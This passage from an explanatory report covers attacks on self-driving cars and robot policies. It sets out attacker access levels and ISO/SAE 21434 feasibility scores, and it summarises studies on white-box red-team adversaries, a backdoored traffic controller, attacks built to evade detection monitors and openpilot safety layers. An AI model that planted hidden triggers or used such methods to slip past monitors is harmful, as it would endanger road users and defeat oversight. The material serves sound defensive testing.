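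Public knowledge can also go out of date. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) reports that Waymo's cars, long known as polite, had begun to drive more aggressively. One witness saw two change lanes together in a San Francisco tunnel. In WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets*, an engineering professor describes a Waymo car that crept forward before a pedestrian had finished crossing. EVmagz's *Waymo Robotaxis Shift to More Assertive Driving Style Confirmed by Alphabet Unit* reports that a Waymo product director confirmed the change, which was meant to stop the cars from disrupting traffic.

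Someone who had learned to expect these cars to wait a long time would now sometimes be wrong. The Austin driver's method may still work, because even an assertive car should brake for a vehicle already in its path. A careful human driver would do the same, so her success isn't evidence of a defect in Waymo's policy.

Her experience would help the merging driver only a little. It suggests that a robotaxi will brake for a car that really cuts in, which most people would have guessed, but it doesn't show which movements would make the robotaxi brake hard for a car that stays in its own lane.

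## Which attacks does each level of access allow, and what should developers test against?

An attacker's options depend on what they know about the victim and what they can do to it. The table below combines five levels of knowledge with three capabilities. Each cell gives a kind of attack and, in brackets, the best physical evidence for it. "Undemonstrated" means researchers don't appear to have shown the attack working on a physical robot or car.

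| What the attacker has | Moving in the shared world | Placing objects | Altering sensor data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings and public models only | Train an adversary against an imitation of the victim (undemonstrated) | Design stickers on public models and hope they transfer (hid a stop sign from one commercial car) | Compute false observations with a surrogate (drove a small robot off its track) |
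| A few encounters | Exploit visible habits, such as yielding (one driver reports doing this on public roads) | Try out signs prepared on other models (fooled a production car) | Correct an attack prepared from recordings (undemonstrated) |
| Unlimited action sampling | Train an adversarial policy (disrupted a group of small robots, after training on exact copies) | Search by trial and error for harmful objects and positions (undemonstrated) | Learn disturbances by trial and error (made a walking robot lose its balance, after training on a copy) |
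| Network queries | Plan ahead using the victim's predicted replies, as in Go (undemonstrated) | Set up roadside lights that blind a camera (designed for real roads) | Train a network to alter camera images (undemonstrated) |
| Weights | Read the victim's internal state while acting (undemonstrated) | Design patterned objects and patches (misdirected a real robot) | Calculate the most harmful small change (drove the same small robot off its track) |

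The roadside lights come from *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which presents attacks on the software that maps the road as a car drives. The attacker prepares everything in advance and never steps onto the road. They need to query the mapping model to plan how to blind the camera, and they need the model's weights to design a patch for a roadside board.

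Moving is the easiest of the three capabilities to get, but its column has the least evidence from physical tests. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues found a similar gap in their taxonomy of attacks that make a whole vehicle fail. Only one of its 21 papers attacked a vehicle's prediction or planning, and most of the objects that attackers used stayed still, though one attack used small flying pictures to lure drones off course.

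### A passing driver, an owner and an insider

The taxonomy separates three kinds of attacker. An outside attacker changes the vehicle's surroundings or interferes with its sensors. An inside attacker at inference time changes the model's input while the vehicle is running, for example with malware. An inside attacker at training time corrupts the model's training data. The taxonomy lists 12 papers with outside attackers, 6 with attackers who change the input and 3 with attackers who corrupt the training data, counting one paper twice.

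A passing driver who wants to make a self-driving car brake is an outside attacker who encounters the car only a few times. Those encounters are enough to exploit the car's tendency to yield, but not to find subtler weaknesses.

Someone who owns the same model of car can learn much more. *Beyond Crash* assumes that an attacker who knows a car's make and model can get the weights of its driving model. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* assumes that an attacker can reverse-engineer a rented or purchased car. Not every owner could do this, so an owner's knowledge might range from unlimited samples of the driving model's actions to its weights. But owning one car gives no control over anybody else's, so an owner attacking another car on the highway can do only what the passing driver can, such as moving nearby or carrying a patch.

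An insider at the manufacturer may have the weights, the simulator and the training data, and could plant a weakness instead of searching for one. The taxonomy includes *Stop-and-Go* (2021), in which Wang, Sarkar and colleagues corrupted the training of a controller for congested traffic. When the attacker's car created a certain combination of speed and position, the victim accelerated or slowed down wrongly and hit the vehicle in front. An insider could similarly train a vehicle to brake hard when another car merges in a particular way. Anyone who knew the trigger could then use it without further access, and ordinary tests would miss it unless they happened to include the trigger.

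### How do vehicle engineers grade an attack's feasibility?

Car manufacturers already have a method for estimating how easily someone could carry out an attack. It is part of ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity engineering standard for the electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles (ISO/SAE, 2021). Engineers who follow the standard rate an attack's impact and feasibility, then combine the ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5 (Breier and Hou, *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, 2026). A United Nations regulation requires a risk assessment before a vehicle can be approved.

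The standard gives three example methods for rating feasibility. The most detailed one adds up points for five factors:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the system | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
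| Equipment | Standard 0, specialized 4, custom-made 7, several custom-made items 9 |

A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. A high rating means the attack takes little effort (*Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems*, 2023).

Here is a rough rating of the merging attack for four people who might attempt it. The points are estimates based partly on the training times worked out earlier.

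| Factor | Passing driver who trains on the road | Owner who trains on a copy in a simulator | Insider who uses the weights | Driver who repeats a published maneuver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 17 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Expertise | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 31 | 15 | 26 | 5 |
| Feasibility | Very low | Medium | Very low | High |

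The passing driver gets 17 points for time because 100,000 merges would take an estimated 150 days. If 4,000 merges were enough, the work would take about six days and the total score would fall to 15, a medium rating. The rating therefore depends heavily on how many merges the attack needs, which nobody has measured for a real car.

The insider's very low rating looks wrong, because an insider already has the weights. The knowledge factor measures how closely the company guards the information, which makes sense for outsiders but not for employees. Without points for knowledge, the insider's total would also be 15.

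The last column shows why a rating can become outdated. Breier and Hou note that the first attacker may need months to develop a method that others can copy quickly. In their example, an attack that uses an electromagnetic pulse to disrupt a check on a car's software could receive any of the four ratings, depending on whether someone had published it and who had access to the part. They recommend rating the attack for someone who copies it, because vehicles can stay in service for well over a decade.

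They also report criticism from within the industry that this method gives inconsistent results, partly because analysts interpret "window of opportunity" very differently. The other two methods rate every attack that requires physical access to a component as very low, even if the component is poorly protected.

Assuming that an attacker needs secret knowledge can also make an attack look harder than it is. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) compares two attackers who can overwrite the signal that reports a car's position in its lane on the car's internal network. One has confidential design data, and the other has only recordings of normal driving. In simulation, both pushed the car about 1.25 meters off its intended path, enough to leave the lane, and kept it outside the lane for about 9.2 seconds of the 9.6-second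 attack.

The attack with design data scored 21 points, which means low feasibility, and the attack from recordings scored 8, which means high feasibility. Of the 13-point difference, 7 points came from knowledge, 3 from time, and 3 from expertise. The damage was the same in both attacks, but the risk value was 3 for the attack with design data and 5, the maximum, for the attack from recordings.

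The simulated vehicle weighed only 380 kilograms and drove at 20 km/h, so the result may not carry over to an ordinary car. Ud din and Ahmed also gave only 4 points for window of opportunity, although the attacker has to get between a sensor and the steering computer. If they had given 10 points instead, the attack from recordings would score 14, which is medium.

### Adversaries that read the victim's internal state

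Developers can give a test adversary much more information than an outside attacker would have. Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, studied how much this helps. An ordinary adversarial policy chooses its action from the state of the game, s_t. Their white-box adversary chooses from

(s_t, m_t)

where m_t is information taken from the victim's network at the same timestep. They compared three versions of m_t with an ordinary adversary that receives nothing extra:

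- the probabilities of the victim's actions and its value estimate
- the activations in the last layer before the network's outputs
- all of the above

The action probabilities show the adversary what the victim is likely to do next. The value estimate helps the adversary judge its own position, because in a contest what is good for the victim is usually bad for the adversary. The activations contain more general information about how the victim represents the game.

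The victims were 20 policies for simulated 11-a-side football. Casper and colleagues trained each victim and each adversary for 50 million timesteps. All three white-box versions learned faster than the ordinary adversary and finished with better results. The two that could read activations did as well after 5 million timesteps as the ordinary adversary after 50 million.

The version that received probabilities and value estimates improved less, but its advantage was still statistically significant. An attacker could get that information by querying the network, without the weights, if the network returns a value estimate. The stronger form of gray-box access therefore gives an attacker part of the benefit of white-box access.

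If an adversary for the merging car also learned ten times faster, it would need 10,000 merges instead of 100,000. But it would also need the victim's internal state at every timestep. In the football game, both players see the same state, so the attacker can compute this by running a copy of the victim's network. On a highway, an attacker with the weights would also need the live images from the victim's cameras. A developer has those images in a simulator, so the method suits testing much better than attacking.

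The other experiments gave weaker results. In one, an adversary changed the activations of GPT-2, a small language model, to make it write toxic text. An adversary that could also read the activations learned faster, but after 150,000 timesteps it did about as well as one that couldn't. In another, Casper and colleagues trained a simulated running robot against adversaries to make it more robust. Using a white-box adversary gave no clear improvement over using an ordinary one.

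### Does this favor the defenders?

Casper and colleagues argue that white-box attacks give defenders an advantage, because developers always have their system's weights and attackers usually don't. Developers can therefore search for weaknesses more efficiently than attackers can, and fix them before release. Casper and colleagues also conclude that outside auditors may need the same access as developers, since auditors limited to ordinary queries could miss weaknesses that developers would find.

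The football results support the claim about finding weaknesses. The claim about fixing them has less support, given the result with the running robot. KataGo's developers also had full access, and attackers still found new ways to beat each retrained version. Developers also have to deal with every serious weakness, because an attacker needs only one. They have no access advantage with published models such as openpilot's, because everyone has the weights.

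### How much access should testers assume?

Some researchers think developers should test against attackers with more access than real ones have, because secrecy can fail and an attack developed with full access to one system may work on another. Others think unrealistic assumptions lead researchers to spend time on attacks that nobody could carry out.

There is good evidence that secrecy is an unreliable defense. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues found that almost all the attacks in their taxonomy worked without knowledge of the vehicle's wider design. Breier and Hou recommend treating knowledge of a component as public unless evidence shows that an attacker couldn't recover it from a spare unit. Attacks have also transferred well between robot policies in simulation, where one patch disrupted four policies it wasn't designed for.

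Marchiori and colleagues argue for more realistic tests. They list four things that published attacks on vehicles commonly require: the model's parameters, its outputs, direct control of its input, or a physical object in the right place. Manufacturers guard the parameters and outputs, and changing the input requires breaking into the vehicle. An attacker who places an object has to know the victim's route and cope with changing conditions. They also cite earlier work in which attacks developed on surrogate models often did worse than simple changes to the input. The tests on commercial cars support their argument, since 28 of 30 combinations of attack and car function never worked.

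Testing a model by itself can also exaggerate the danger of an attack. Wong and colleagues found that some driving systems have controllers or GPS-based rules that can override the model after an attack has misled it.

In their survey, Grosse and colleagues found that companies generally either let people query a model and see its outputs or gave them no access at all. Attacks in research often needed more queries than companies allowed. But some attacks need few queries, so Grosse and colleagues still think companies need defenses.

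A sophisticated attack matters less when the attacker has an easier way to do the same damage. Breier and Hou say that one attack path "dominates" another if it can cause at least the same damage and requires no more time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity or equipment. They examined ten published attacks on car components. Seven used a debugging, programming, startup, diagnostic or update function, while only four attacked a cryptographic calculation. Someone who can rewrite a car's camera images may also be able to send commands to its brakes. If so, making the driving policy robust to altered images would do little to protect the car until its developers had secured the brakes.

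Developers should probably assume that attackers know more about the system than most would, but limit them to actions a real attacker could take. Once information leaks, anyone can use it for as long as the same software is on the road, whereas every attacker has to be able to carry out the attack each time. Giving testers the weights also takes little effort and makes them more efficient, while letting them alter every pixel mostly produces failures that another driver could never cause.

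For the merging car, testers would therefore get the weights, a simulator and unlimited resets, but their adversary would have to move as a real car can. They would test the whole driving system, including its controller and safety rules. If they found a harmful movement, they could repeat it with small driving errors, in other weather and without the extra information. Those repeats would help them estimate how often an outsider could succeed, which they can't do from the original test alone.

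### Withholding models, detecting probes and updating

Developers can also try to limit an attacker's access or make it less useful. Keeping the weights secret blocks attacks that use them directly, but an attacker can still use surrogate models, recordings and encounters with the system. Secrecy is a useful defense as long as developers don't count on it to stop every attacker.

Developers can best detect repeated probing when the victim runs on their own computers, where they can log every query and block anyone who sends too many. A robotaxi company could similarly search its fleet's recordings for a car that is often nearby when its robotaxis brake hard. This might catch a driver who was training an adversary through thousands of merges, though commuters who meet the same robotaxis every day would cause false alarms. It would not catch someone who had trained on a private copy and attacked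 only once. The company also couldn't monitor experiments on a car that somebody else had bought and disconnected from the internet.

A car can monitor for attacks while driving, but an attacker can design an attack to avoid detection. Ud din and Ahmed tested seven monitors, each set to raise a false alarm 1% of the time in normal driving. During their attack, none raised an alarm more than 2.4% of the time. When they sent random values instead, the five monitors based on machine learning raised an alarm at least 98.7% of the time. Developers who test a monitor only against crude attacks could badly overestimate how well it detects attacks designed to evade it.

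Updates can stop a known attack, but they help less if the attacker can get each new version, as with KataGo. Breier and Hou recommend that manufacturers also reopen a risk assessment when someone publishes an attack on a similar component, even if their own product hasn't changed.

### Safety layers outside the policy

A separate safety system can prevent an accident even when an attack on the policy succeeds. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* tested this with openpilot 0.9.7 in a driving simulator. The simulated car, traveling at 50 mph, approached slower traffic in six situations, such as another vehicle cutting in or the car ahead braking suddenly.

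The researchers changed openpilot's predictions directly instead of printing patches, by amounts that earlier studies had achieved with patches. One attack made openpilot overestimate the distance to the car ahead by 10 to 38 meters. Another changed the predicted curve of its path by 3%, and a third combined the two. Without safety layers, all 360 runs ended in an accident.

They then added automatic emergency braking, limits on the commands that openpilot could send, and a simulated driver who reacted after 2.5 seconds. The table shows the percentage of accidents that each combination prevented.

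| Safety layers | Distance attack | Steering attack | Both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking that uses the attacked data | 19.17% | 40.00% | 25.83% |
| Emergency braking with its own sensor | 100% | 40.83% | 41.67% |
| Driver | 40.00% | 48.33% | 69.17% |
| Driver and command limits | 45.00% | 45.83% | 38.33% |
| Driver, command limits and emergency braking with its own sensor | 100% | 53.33% | 51.67% |

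Emergency braking prevented every accident in the distance attack when it had its own sensor, but fewer than one in five when it relied on the data under attack. The braking rule was the same in both cases, so most of the benefit came from the independent sensor.

Steering attacks were much harder to stop, because the car could leave its lane before the driver reacted. A driver who reacted in one second prevented 77.5% of these accidents and one who took 3.5 seconds prevented 40%, but a robotaxi has no driver to intervene.

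Adding safety layers sometimes made the results worse. Against both attacks together, the driver alone prevented 69.17% of accidents, but the full combination prevented only 51.67%. The study attributes this to emergency braking, which overrode the driver's actions. However, the driver with command limits but no emergency braking prevented even fewer, 38.33%, so the limits may be a more important cause. The study didn't test the driver with emergency braking alone, which would help settle the question.

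All these attacks try to cause a crash, whereas the merging driver wants the car to brake unnecessarily. Emergency braking can't prevent that, but command limits might reduce the harm. The study's limits cap openpilot's braking at 3.5 meters per second squared. At that rate, a car takes about 2.9 seconds to slow by 10 meters per second, compared with about one second under full braking at 9.8 meters per second squared, so the driver behind would have almost two more seconds to react. A separate system with its own sensor could still apply full braking in a real emergency, and a merging car that never left its lane should not trigger it.
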